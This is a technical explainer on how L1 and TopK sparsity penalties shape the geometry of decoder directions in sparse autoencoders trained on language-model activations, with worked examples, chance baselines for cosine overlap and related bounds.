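# How L1 and TopK sparsity arrange the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders

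## Decoder directions and the two ways of forcing sparsity

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. An SAE learns many directions and represents each snapshot of the larger network's activity as a weighted sum of a few of them. Those directions can spread out evenly, crowd together or point in opposite ways, depending on both the network under study and the rule that keeps each sum short. The field developed around two such rules. The L1 penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the weights, while TopK sets a hard limit on how many weights can be nonzero.

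### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 4,096 entries. Individual entries are rarely easy to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

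The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a property that the network represents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) expect the token "Canada" to activate features such as "country", "North America" and "starts with C" together. According to the superposition hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and there are more of these directions than the space has dimensions. Only n directions can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap, and an active feature then slightly changes the readings of the features it overlaps with. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Without that sparsity, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), it cancels whatever the network gains from representing more features than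 it has dimensions. Researchers have watched superposition arise in toy models (tiny networks with artificial data), but nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check against.

### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE tries to undo the packing. Its one hidden layer has m units, the latents, and m is usually much larger than n. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs for Alibaba's models, uses 65,536 latents for the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B. The standard equations are:

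```
f(x) = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )
x̂    = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m
```

The first line, the encoder, subtracts the decoder bias b_dec from the input. This bias is a fixed vector that serves as the origin. Each row of the matrix W_enc is one latent's encoder vector, and its dot product with the shifted input measures how far that input points in the vector's direction. The encoder then adds the bias b_enc, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each activation fᵢ by that latent's column dᵢ of the decoder matrix W_dec, then adds the products and the decoder bias to get the reconstruction x̂, which should be close to x. Since activations are never negative, a latent can only add its direction, not subtract it, so if the data extend both ways along an axis, representing them takes two latents with opposite directions, called an antipodal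 pair.

Researchers treat the decoder columns, scaled to length one, as candidate features. A decoder column is what its latent contributes to the reconstruction, so training moves it toward directions present in the network's activations. The encoder vector only has to determine when the latent fires, and it may tilt away from the feature's direction to avoid picking up similar features. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated Bricken and colleagues' 2023 work, reported in a comment published with their paper that the median cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

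Decoder directions can also be used to change the network's behaviour. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction from the activation vector while the network generates text. *Qwen-Scope* reports a case where a model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. A latent for Chinese was strongly active, and suppressing its direction produced an English answer. This is decent evidence that the direction affects the model's output, but it doesn't show that the dictionary consists of the network's own units. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether networks are made of features in any fundamental sense.

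### The L1 penalty

With enough active latents almost any SAE can rebuild its input, so training has to make activity expensive. The 2023 papers that started the current line of work did this with an L1 penalty:

```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)
```

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises every latent in proportion to its activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally the penalty would depend on the number of active latents, whose average over inputs is L0, but that number changes in discrete steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The sum of activations is a workable substitute. Choosing λ takes trial and error. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), increasing λ from 2 to 10 on a one-layer model cut L0 from about 100 to about 20 but raised the normalised reconstruction error from 0.03 to 0.13.

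Making a decoder column a thousand times longer and its latent's activation a thousand times smaller leaves the reconstruction unchanged but nearly eliminates the latent's share of the L1 penalty. As Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) explain in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, the 2023 recipe prevents this by fixing every decoder column at length one. Anthropic's 2024 recipe lets the columns take any length and penalizes fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, the activation times the column's length, so this rescaling doesn't reduce the penalty. After training, multiplying each latent's encoder vector and encoder bias by its column's length, and dividing the column by that length, gives a dictionary of unit vectors without changing the outputs.

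A second defect, shrinkage, is harder to fix. The L1 penalty also applies to latents that should be active, so training makes their activations smaller than the values that would best reconstruct the input.

### TopK and its relatives

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought an older idea, the k-sparse autoencoder of 2013, to large language models:

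```
f(x) = TopK( W_enc (x − b_dec) )
loss = ‖x − x̂‖²
```

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. There is no λ, the loss is reconstruction error alone, and k fixes the number of active latents on every input. (The released code adds a ReLU to rule out negative activations, which hardly matters because the k largest values are almost always positive.)

To measure shrinkage, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the set of active latents and re-optimised only the sizes of the activations. The activations rose on average in L1 SAEs, as expected if the penalty had been holding them down, but showed no such drift in TopK SAEs. The correction closed only part of the gap in reconstruction between the two methods. Since the sizes were then optimal, the remaining gap must come from which latents fire or from the decoder directions.

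Both kinds of SAE can have dead latents, which never activate over a long stretch of data, commonly 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a small auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error.

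TopK's weakness is that it uses the same number of latents for every token, however little information the token carries. Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the b × k largest activations across a batch of b inputs, so k becomes the average number of latents per input. In their test, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooling, so the result for one input no longer depends on the others in its batch.

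JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Training usually adds a penalty on the number of active latents and uses an approximate gradient, because both the activation and the count jump at the threshold. *AbsTopK* (2025) connects these rules to sparse coding, which represents a signal using few components. In this framework, ReLU corresponds to a penalty on the sum of activations, while TopK and JumpReLU correspond to a penalty on the number of nonzero activations.

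### One input, both rules

Suppose an L1 SAE with λ = 1 and a TopK SAE with k = 2 each have three latents in a three-dimensional space, and their decoder directions are the three axes. The decoder bias is zero and each encoder vector equals its decoder direction. Because the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the activation that minimises the L1 loss is the input's coordinate minus λ/2 = 0.5, or zero if that is negative. An encoder bias of −0.5 produces exactly this activation.

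| Input | Rule | Activations | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0.2) | L1 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.54 |
| (3, 1, 0.2) | TopK | 3, 1, 0 | 0.04 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | L1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.29 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | TopK | 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 0.04 |

On the first input, both rules activate the same latents, and the difference in error comes entirely from L1 shrinkage. Raising the L1 activations from 2.5 to 3 and from 0.5 to 1 reduces the L1 error to 0.04. On the weak second input, the L1 SAE activates no latents, while TopK still activates two.

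If we add a fourth latent with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which overlaps the first two axes, and feed the first input to the TopK SAE again, the fourth latent scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The second latent scores only 1, so the fourth replaces it. The reconstruction becomes 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.56, 2.08, 0), and the error rises from 0.04 to 3.64 because the SAE counts the component shared by the two active directions twice.

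Training can reduce the error by changing the encoder or by moving the decoder directions apart. If the decoder stays fixed and the encoder vectors become (1, −0.75, 0) for the first latent and (0, 1.25, 0) for the fourth, the activations are 2.25 and 1.25, and the error returns to 0.04. Each of these encoder vectors then has a cosine of 0.8 with its own decoder direction, a mild version of the mismatch that Nanda measured. Which change happens, and for which latents, depends on what the data contain and which change the sparsity rule makes easier.

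### What current SAEs use

Pure L1 training is now used mostly as a baseline. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the widely used SAELens software library, labels both L1 and plain TopK as legacy methods and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most purposes. It also lists Matryoshka BatchTopK, a variant that must reconstruct the input from each of several nested portions of the dictionary, as state of the art.

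Released SAEs only partly follow that advice. *Qwen-Scope* uses plain TopK with k at 50 or 100. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama 3.1, also uses TopK, while both generations of Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma models, use JumpReLU. The newer generation, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), penalises the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, and rescales every decoder column to length one after each training step. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) also uses JumpReLU, with a sparsity penalty that levels off for large activations and still includes the decoder column's length.

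Research papers use a mix of these methods. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains L1 SAEs at six penalty strengths alongside BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares L1 with a similar set of methods on Llama 3.1. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates the TopK SAEs that OpenAI released for GPT-2 in 2024, along with the Gemma, Llama and Qwen suites. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses TopK dictionaries for Llama and Qwen but a JumpReLU dictionary for Gemma. If the Gemma directions in that study were arranged differently from the others, the cause could be the model or the sparsity rule, and comparing the dictionaries alone would not be enough to tell which.

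Trained SAEs present the same problem on a larger scale. The Qwen3-8B dictionary has 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, which makes about two billion pairs, and some overlap is unavoidable. How much overlap should we expect from chance and from the training rule? When a group of directions overlaps more than that, does the excess reflect related features in the network or an artefact of training? Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give evidence that training could be the cause. In their experiments, a badly chosen L0 was enough to make latents absorb pieces of other, correlated features, and they believe that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low. If the excess does come from training, is it worth reducing, given that a dictionary with less overlap may reconstruct the network's activity less well?

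## Measuring the arrangement and knowing what chance predicts

Measuring how a dictionary's directions are arranged requires little more than the decoder matrix and a list of which latents ever fire. The running example uses the dimensions of the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on Gemma-2-2b. The model's activation vectors have d = 2,304 entries, and each SAE has m = 32,768 latents, which form about 537 million pairs.

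### Preparing the decoder

The first step is to drop the dead latents. A dead latent's decoder column still has a direction and enters every average, although deleting it would change nothing that the SAE computes. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) point out in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that two SAEs with identical behaviour can therefore get different scores. If 30% of the latents are dead, only 49% of the pairs join two live ones, and the rest partly reflect where training happened to leave the dead columns. Finding the dead latents requires running the SAE on data, so the write-up should report the number of tokens used. From here on, m counts only live latents.

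The next step is to scale every column to length one and its latent's activations inversely, as *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) does. Without this step, differences in column length can look like differences in arrangement. Borobia and colleagues report that shrinking a few columns of a random dictionary, without changing any directions, changed their overlap score by more than any trained dictionary in their sample exceeded its random control.

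If D is the normalised decoder, DᵀD contains the cosine between every pair of decoder directions. In 32-bit numbers, this table takes 4.3 GB for the example and 17 GB for the 65,536 latents of the Qwen3-8B dictionary, so it is easier to work through blocks of rows and store only summaries. It helps to keep the sign of each cosine at this stage, because near-duplicates and near-opposites usually have different explanations.

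### What to report

**The histogram of signed cosines** is the first measurement to make, alongside the same histogram for a random matrix of the same shape. The count axis needs to be logarithmic because a few thousand unusual pairs among 537 million would be invisible on a linear one. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) made this comparison for SAEs trained on several layers of a model at once, and found slightly heavier tails than chance and a slight shift towards positive values. However, a histogram doesn't show which latents produced its tail. A thousand pairs above 0.5 could have no latents in common, or they could all come from one cluster of about 45 latents.

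**The mean absolute cosine** averages the size of the cosine over all pairs:

```
mean absolute cosine = 2 / (m(m − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} |dᵢ · dⱼ|
```

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the mean absolute cosine as a guide to k, since a latent that mixes in pieces of many features should overlap a little with many other latents. It detects such diffuse overlap well but concentrated overlap poorly. If half the latents in the example have random directions and the other half are their exact opposites, every latent belongs to an antipodal pair, but the mean absolute cosine is 0.01665, against 0.01662 for a fully random dictionary. Placing 1,000 latents in a single plane would raise it to about 0.0172, which could easily be mistaken for slight mixing across all latents.

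The largest and smallest cosines between a latent's decoder direction and all the others identify its **nearest and most opposed neighbours**. Plotting the two distributions separately keeps near-duplicates distinct from opposites. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) records only the cosine of largest magnitude, alongside an antipodality score that also uses the encoder. Under the single-cosine measure, a latent with a near-duplicate at 0.8 and an opposite at −0.7 appears only as 0.8. Neither the pair of cosines nor the single one shows whether a latent has one close neighbour or fifty.

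**The Babel function** adds up several neighbours:

```
μ₁(r) = max over j of the sum of the r largest |dᵢ · dⱼ|, i ≠ j
```

μ₁(r) is the largest sum, across all latents in the dictionary, of a latent's r largest absolute cosines with the others. At r = 1 this is the largest absolute cosine in the dictionary, which the signal-processing literature calls the coherence. *Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit With Noise Stabilization* (2015) notes that μ₁(r) is at most r times the coherence. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, prefer the sum because one outlying pair can make the coherence high even when the rest of the dictionary is well spread. *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (2010) similarly argues that sums are better suited to measuring how overlap affects a representation built from several directions.

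Suppose one dictionary has a single pair of latents with cosine 0.9 and all other cosines below 0.1, while another has eleven latents whose pairwise cosines are all 0.5. The first looks worse by largest cosine, but its Babel value at r = 10 is at most 1.8, compared with 5 for the second. If r other latents each have activation 1, together they shift the reading along any given decoder direction by at most the Babel value μ₁(r), so a sensible r is the SAE's L0.

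The formula takes a maximum over latents, so one latent with an unusually large total can determine the value, and reports should also give the median total across latents. μ₁(r) only loosely reflects how well r other directions can approximate a given one, although Costa and colleagues describe it that way. For example, if a direction has two neighbours, each at a cosine of 0.71 to it, the Babel total is 1.41 whether the neighbours are perpendicular to each other or identical. Perpendicular neighbours can rebuild the direction exactly, while identical ones recover only half its squared length.

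None of these measures account for how the latents behave on data. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that neither decoder similarity nor activation similarity constrains the other, even in an SAE that reconstructs perfectly. For example, two latents can share a direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together.

### What random directions predict

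The cosine between two independent random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along an axis, the cosine is the second vector's coordinate on that axis. This coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The second vector's d coordinates all have the same distribution and their squares sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d. In high dimensions, the cosine's distribution is close to normal. The mean absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the mean absolute cosine is about √(2/(πd)).

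| | Gemma-2-2b example | Qwen3-8B dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions d | 2,304 | 4,096 |
| Directions m | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| Root-mean-square cosine, random | 0.0208 | 0.0156 |
| Root-mean-square cosine, lowest possible | 0.0201 | 0.0151 |
| Mean absolute cosine, random | 0.0166 | 0.0125 |
| Typical latent's nearest neighbour, random | 0.086 | 0.067 |
| Largest absolute cosine of all pairs, random | 0.13 | 0.10 |

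The last two rows are estimates from the normal curve, but measuring them on a random matrix of the right shape is just as easy. These two values depend on m as well as d, because a larger dictionary gives each latent more chances of a close neighbour. The root-mean-square and mean absolute cosines of random directions depend only on d, and the mean absolute cosine is about 0.80 of the root-mean-square. A ratio well below 0.80 in a trained dictionary means that a minority of pairs accounts for much of the overlap.

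### The Welch bound

The "lowest possible" row comes from the Welch bound, which limits how far any arrangement can reduce the mean squared cosine. Murdock, Cazenavette and Lucey (2021), in *Reframing Neural Networks*, derive it from the table of cosines G = DᵀD. The diagonal of G consists of m ones, so its eigenvalues sum to m. At most d of them can be nonzero, because the directions live in d dimensions. The squares of d numbers that sum to m add up to at least m²/d, and for a symmetric matrix such as G the sum of squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared entries. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the m(m − 1) remaining entries gives:

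```
mean squared cosine ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1))
```

For the example, this is 30,464 / (2,304 × 32,767) ≈ 0.000404, whose square root is 0.0201. Equality requires all d eigenvalues to be the same, which happens when the directions cover every dimension of the space equally (a tight frame).

At this size, random directions reach 0.0208, within 4% of the bound, so being close to the bound does not show that a dictionary has learned anything or that its directions are well spread. Borobia and colleagues point out that stacked copies of the same perpendicular axes meet the bound exactly. Fourteen copies of the 2,304 axes make 32,256 directions, nearly as many as in the example. A lower mean absolute cosine is not always better, since the mean for these copies is 0.0004, about a fortieth of the random value, even though every direction has 13 exact duplicates.

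*Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (2021) identifies the bound's general weakness, which is that it concerns the set of directions as a whole. An SAE uses only a small subset of its directions on each input, and the classical guarantees about small subsets don't help much here. According to Murdock and colleagues, a representation is certain to be the unique sparsest one if it uses fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) directions, where μ is the largest absolute cosine. Since μ can't be below the root-mean-square value of 0.0201, no dictionary of the example's shape can guarantee this beyond 25 active latents, and a random one guarantees it only up to 4. The *Qwen-Scope* SAEs use 50 or 100. These are worst-case guarantees, so a dictionary that fails them may still be useful, but they can't be used to show that it is.

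### Trained dictionaries against chance

Borobia and colleagues compared 24 released SAE decoders and 16 released output matrices from the MLP layers of a language model with random matrices of the same shape. Their score differs from an average of squared cosines because each direction is read out with the vector that picks up the least interference from the others. The remaining squared interference is averaged and divided by the Welch value, so the minimum score is 1. The random matrices scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 released matrices scored higher than their random controls, from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The top score came from layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, while the same model's last layer scored 1.0178. Scores varied much less with dictionary width, staying between 1.067 and 1.075 on one layer of Pythia-160m, a small open model, as the dictionary grew from 5 to 85 directions per dimension.

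The excess could come from the network or from fitting an SAE to it. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, trained SAEs with the same recipe on SmolLM2-135M and on a copy with random weights. Across ten layers, the SAEs on the random copy scored 1.0038 to 1.0065, while those on the trained model scored at least 1.0105. This is good evidence that the recipe doesn't produce most of the excess by itself, although it comes from only one pair of models. It also leaves the question open for L1, because the SAEs in the study were TopK and JumpReLU-style. Where compute allows, the same SAE trained on a randomly initialised copy of the network is a useful second baseline. Unlike a random matrix, which shows only what geometry produces, it includes the effects of training an SAE.

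In an early L1 SAE, trained on a layer of about 2,000 neurons, the plain cosines depart further from chance. Among latents that fired more often than once in 10,000 inputs, the cosines had a variance of 0.002, against 0.0005 for random directions. Their standard deviation was therefore twice what chance predicts, and about what random directions would have in 500 dimensions. The mean cosine was also slightly positive, at 0.0026. Discarding the latents that depended on only a few neurons didn't remove the effect. Without a control on a network with random weights, we can't tell whether the effect comes from the L1 penalty or from the network. Neuron activations are also an awkward test, because the individual neuron axes are already special directions.

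### How far negative cosines can go

Add all m directions into one vector s. Its squared length is m plus the sum of the cosines over all ordered pairs, and a squared length can't be negative:

```
‖s‖² = m + m(m − 1) × (mean cosine) ≥ 0
mean cosine ≥ −1 / (m − 1)
```

In the example, the floor is −0.00003, so the mean can't be noticeably negative. A positive mean indicates that the directions share a common component. *Two are better than one* (Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon, 2011) defines a version for single directions, the average coherence. It sums each direction's signed cosines with all the others, takes the largest sum in absolute value, and divides it by m − 1. Positive and negative cosines cancel in these sums, so a dictionary with many duplicate and opposite directions can still have a low average coherence.

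The same floor applies to any group of latents. Three directions can all have a cosine similarity of −0.5 with one another, 120 degrees apart in a plane, but the average pairwise cosine similarity of eleven directions can't be below −0.1. So only pairs and very small groups of directions can all strongly oppose one another.

At most d + 1 directions can all have negative cosines with one another. Suppose there were d + 2. Then some numbers cᵢ, not all zero, would satisfy both Σcᵢdᵢ = 0 and Σcᵢ = 0, because these are d + 1 linear equations in d + 2 unknowns. Moving the terms with negative cᵢ to the other side of the first equation gives two sums with positive weights that equal the same vector w. The squared length of w is then a positively weighted sum of cosines between directions on one side and directions on the other. Those cosines are all negative, so the squared length would be negative,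 which is impossible.

If the cosines may be zero as well as negative, the limit rises to 2d directions, which the d axes and their opposites reach. We can prove this by picking one direction and removing its component from all the others. This subtracts a product of two non-positive numbers from each remaining inner product, so none becomes positive. Only the exact opposite of the chosen direction, if present, becomes zero. Each step therefore removes one dimension and at most two directions. In the example, the limits are 2,305 directions for negative cosines and 4,608 if zeros are allowed, both well below the 32,768 latents, so some pairs must have positive cosines.

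The pairs with positive cosines can be very few, however. For example, a set could contain 14 copies of each of 2,305 directions, with a cosine of −1/2,304 between any two different directions. More than 99.9% of all pairs would then have negative cosines, but these would be only about −0.0004, so a count of negative cosines means little without their sizes.

### Why each direction has an opposed neighbour

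Some negative cosines are unavoidable for a different reason: latents can add their directions but never subtract them. Take any latent i, and suppose that for at least one input the reconstruction lies behind the decoder bias as seen along dᵢ, meaning that dᵢ · (x̂ − b_dec) is negative. Since x̂ − b_dec is the sum of the active directions,

```
dᵢ · (x̂ − b_dec) = fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} fⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ) < 0
```

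The activation fᵢ is zero or positive, so at least one term in the sum must be negative. Its fⱼ can't be negative either, so dᵢ · dⱼ < 0. If the SAE can reconstruct activations on every side of the decoder bias, then every decoder direction has a negative cosine with at least one other. The argument fails for latent i if no reconstruction lies on the opposite side of the bias from dᵢ, for instance because the bias is at the edge of the data.

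The equation also gives a minimum strength for the opposition. If the reconstruction reaches a distance t behind the bias along dᵢ, and the activations of the other latents total A, then some neighbour has a cosine of −t/A or lower with dᵢ. With t = 5 and A = 100, that is −0.05. A random dictionary of the example's size already meets this requirement, because a typical latent's most opposed neighbour has a cosine near −0.086. Many weakly opposed latents can together reconstruct a point directly behind the bias, but a single latent that has to do so alone needs a cosine of −1.

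Half the pairs in a random dictionary have negative cosines, so they can be a finding only if they are more negative or more numerous than chance predicts. Among the 537 million pairs of a random dictionary with the example's shape, the most negative cosine should be around −0.12. If a trained dictionary of that shape has thousands of pairs below −0.2, or even a few near −0.9, chance doesn't explain them.

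## What to expect from an L1 penalty

Chance produces only weak overlap and weak opposition between decoder directions. An L1 penalty can produce much stronger versions of both, because it penalizes the sum of the activations an SAE uses to reach a point. Decoder directions have length one, so each activation is a distance travelled along a direction. The shortest path from the decoder bias to a point is a straight line, so the activations needed to reach a point at distance r from the bias must sum to at least r. They sum to exactly r only if every active latent's direction points straight from the bias to the point. For example, if the bias is at the origin, the point (1, 1) is at distance 1.41. Two latents along the axes reach it with activations that sum to 2, while one latent along the diagonal reaches it with an activation of 1.41.

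L1 training can therefore lower its loss by aiming directions at places where data lie, whether or not those directions are features of the network. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, raised this worry early on, arguing that the penalty may lead latents to represent common combinations of features instead of the individual features. How far this goes depends on the data and on how many latents are available. (Costs without a named source are the author's own calculations. They assume exact reconstruction, which is what a very weak penalty approaches.)

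### Data along one line

Suppose the data along some direction take the values 0, 1 and 2 on 30%, 40% and 30% of inputs. With the bias at 0, a single latent can reconstruct these values with activations of 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.0. With the bias at 1, an antipodal pair (two latents with opposite decoder directions) needs an activation of 1 on the 60% of inputs at 0 or 2 and none on the rest, so the average falls to 0.6. With latents pointing both ways, the average activation equals the average distance from the data to the bias. The median minimises that distance, so the L1 penalty is lowest here for an antipodal pair with the bias at the median.

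If the shares are 60%, 20% and 20% instead, the median is 0. One latent starting at 0 has an average L1 penalty of 0.6, and a pair starting at 1 has an average penalty of 0.8, so using a second latent no longer reduces the penalty.

Counting active latents can favor a different arrangement than summing their activations. With shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the antipodal pair has a lower total activation than the single latent (0.7 against 0.9), but one of the pair is active on 70% of inputs, while the single latent is active on 60%. In such a case, the pair results from using an L1 penalty instead of counting active latents.

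*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that, for one-dimensional data, the optimum never needs more than two latents, however the values are distributed. The theory concerns ideal dictionary learning, where the activations on each input are chosen to minimise the loss rather than computed by an encoder. Giving a small cluster of very high values its own latent would not lower the loss, because that latent would point the same way as an existing one. For a weak penalty, one latent is enough if more than half the data sit at the extreme value; otherwise the optimum uses two opposite latents. An ordinary encoder can produce the ideal activations in one dimension, so the result also covers real SAEs, and it is a candidate explanation for the dense antipodal latents in language models. When Dorrell optimised ten latents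 on one-dimensional data, only two ended up active.

The same analysis shows that two latents with the same direction can divide the inputs between them without increasing the L1 penalty, so we shouldn't expect the penalty to remove near-identical directions.

### Data in a plane

If the data lie on a circle of radius 1 around the bias, and m latents have evenly spaced directions in that plane, the L1 norm of the activations is largest for a point midway between two neighbouring directions, at an angle of π/m from each. Activating both latents equally cancels their sideways components, and each unit of activation moves the reconstruction cos(π/m) towards the point, so the L1 norm there is 1/cos(π/m).

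| Directions m | Worst cost | Average cost | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.65 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.92 |

Three directions are enough to reach every point in the plane. Adding more improves only the L1 penalty, and it introduces positive cosines between neighbouring directions. The improvement shrinks quickly, from an average of 0.22 per input when going from 4 to 8 directions to 0.04 when going from 8 to 16. An SAE with a limited number of latents should place many directions in a plane only if the data there are frequent or strong enough to justify it, which is one possible source of tiling.

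In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a version of this for any number of dimensions above one. They take a feature that fills q dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and a dictionary that already contains q perpendicular directions spanning those dimensions. Their setup allows negative activations, so these q directions can reconstruct every input exactly. They then ask whether adding one more direction can still lower the L1 loss.

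Because of shrinkage, adding a latent can lower the loss even when the dictionary already has one for each of the q directions. Dalili and Mahdavi, like Dorrell, scale the loss so that the penalty shrinks each active latent by λ, and we do the same from here on. (With the loss as written earlier, the shrinkage was λ/2.) If the penalty is weak enough, some inputs use all q directions. Their reconstruction error has a component of size λ along each direction, so its length is λ√q. Slightly activating a new latent that points along this error reduces the error term at a rate of λ√q and raises the penalty at a rate of λ, so the loss falls.

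Dalili and Mahdavi also show that spare latents that only duplicate the q directions aren't stuck there, because a continuous path leads from the duplicates to a strictly lower loss. They don't claim any of this for TopK, which has no penalty to cause shrinkage.

### With unlimited latents

With an unlimited number of latents, this process would continue until no input used more than one direction. Whenever an input uses two, a new latent pointing straight at the reconstruction could produce it with less total activation. In Dorrell's wide limit, the dictionary therefore needs a separate direction for each ray of data, where a ray is a half-line starting at the decoder bias. Each activation equals the input's distance from the bias minus λ, and inputs within λ of the bias activate nothing. For a weak penalty, the bias is at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance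 to the data.

The one-dimensional result is a special case, since a line has at most two rays from any point. Dorrell also trained a dictionary of 30 latents on data in the shape of a cross. The bias settled at the center, and only four latents were active, one for each arm, forming two antipodal pairs. The other 26 could not lower the loss any further.

In language-model activations, presumably hardly any two inputs lie on exactly the same ray. If so, widening an L1 dictionary should keep producing more specific latents with closer neighbours. By Dorrell's test, another latent can reduce the loss only if some input has a reconstruction error longer than λ, so this would stop once no input does. An L1 SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, is far from that point. Its λ is about 2.3 on a typical input, while its errors have a standard deviation of about 3 in the direction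 where they vary most alone.

An ordinary SAE couldn't reach the limit anyway. According to a comment under Till's post, a single-layer encoder can't stop latents from firing on nearby directions unless all inputs have the same length. An input of length 3 at 60 degrees to a latent's encoder vector scores higher than an aligned input of length 1, so any threshold that admits the aligned input also admits the longer one.

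### Which latents can coexist

Real dictionaries have far fewer latents than rays, so latents have to be combined. Dorrell's main result is a condition that the cosines between their decoder directions must satisfy at any local optimum. It applies whether the decoder columns have a fixed length or the penalty is weighted by their length, because the two versions of L1 have the same optima up to rescaling. Dorrell derives the condition with convex analysis, but for a single pair of latents a simpler argument gives the same inequality.

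Take latents i and j, whose directions have cosine c. Their joint contribution to the reconstruction can be rewritten for any small δ:

```
fᵢdᵢ + fⱼdⱼ = (fᵢ − δfⱼ) dᵢ + fⱼ (dⱼ + δdᵢ)
```

The right-hand side adds δ times latent i's direction to latent j's direction. Latent i then needs δfⱼ less activation, but latent j's direction is longer by about δc, which adds δc·fⱼ to a penalty that accounts for length. On average, this penalty falls by δ(1 − c) times the mean of fⱼ.

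The obstacle is that activations can't be negative. On an input where latent j is active and latent i is off, the new activation fᵢ − δfⱼ would be below zero. To repair this, we can raise latent i by the same amount on every input and shift the decoder bias back to compensate. The amount needed is δM, where M is the largest value fⱼ takes while latent i is off. The move therefore lowers the loss unless

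```
M ≥ (1 − c) × mean of fⱼ over all inputs
```

Latent j must at some point reach its own mean while latent i is off if the two latents are perpendicular, or twice its mean if they are opposite. These conditions are usually easy to meet because the mean includes all the inputs where latent j is off. If latent j fires with strength 5 on 1% of inputs, its mean is 0.05, and a single firing of strength 0.1 with latent i off is enough for any angle.

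Reversing the move gives a second limit, which matters only for latents that are never off together. The smallest value fⱼ takes while latent i is off can't exceed (1 − c) times its mean. Two such latents can't have closely aligned directions, since they would largely explain the same data and could be merged with little increase in the loss.

The full condition covers all the other latents at once. It must be possible to weight the inputs with latent i off so that every other latent j has a weighted average activation of exactly (1 − cᵢⱼ) times its overall mean. For example, latents might represent mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish", with some inputs belonging to none of them. Dorrell shows that these latents meet the condition if their directions are perpendicular. If at least half of all inputs belong to no category, the latents meet it at any angles.

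So the condition barely constrains the decoder directions of independent, sparse features. When the penalty is weak and each latent tracks one feature, the angles between decoder directions nearly match those between the directions the network uses for the features, so overlap in the dictionary is evidence of overlap in the network. Once the penalty is no longer weak, correlated features mix slightly.

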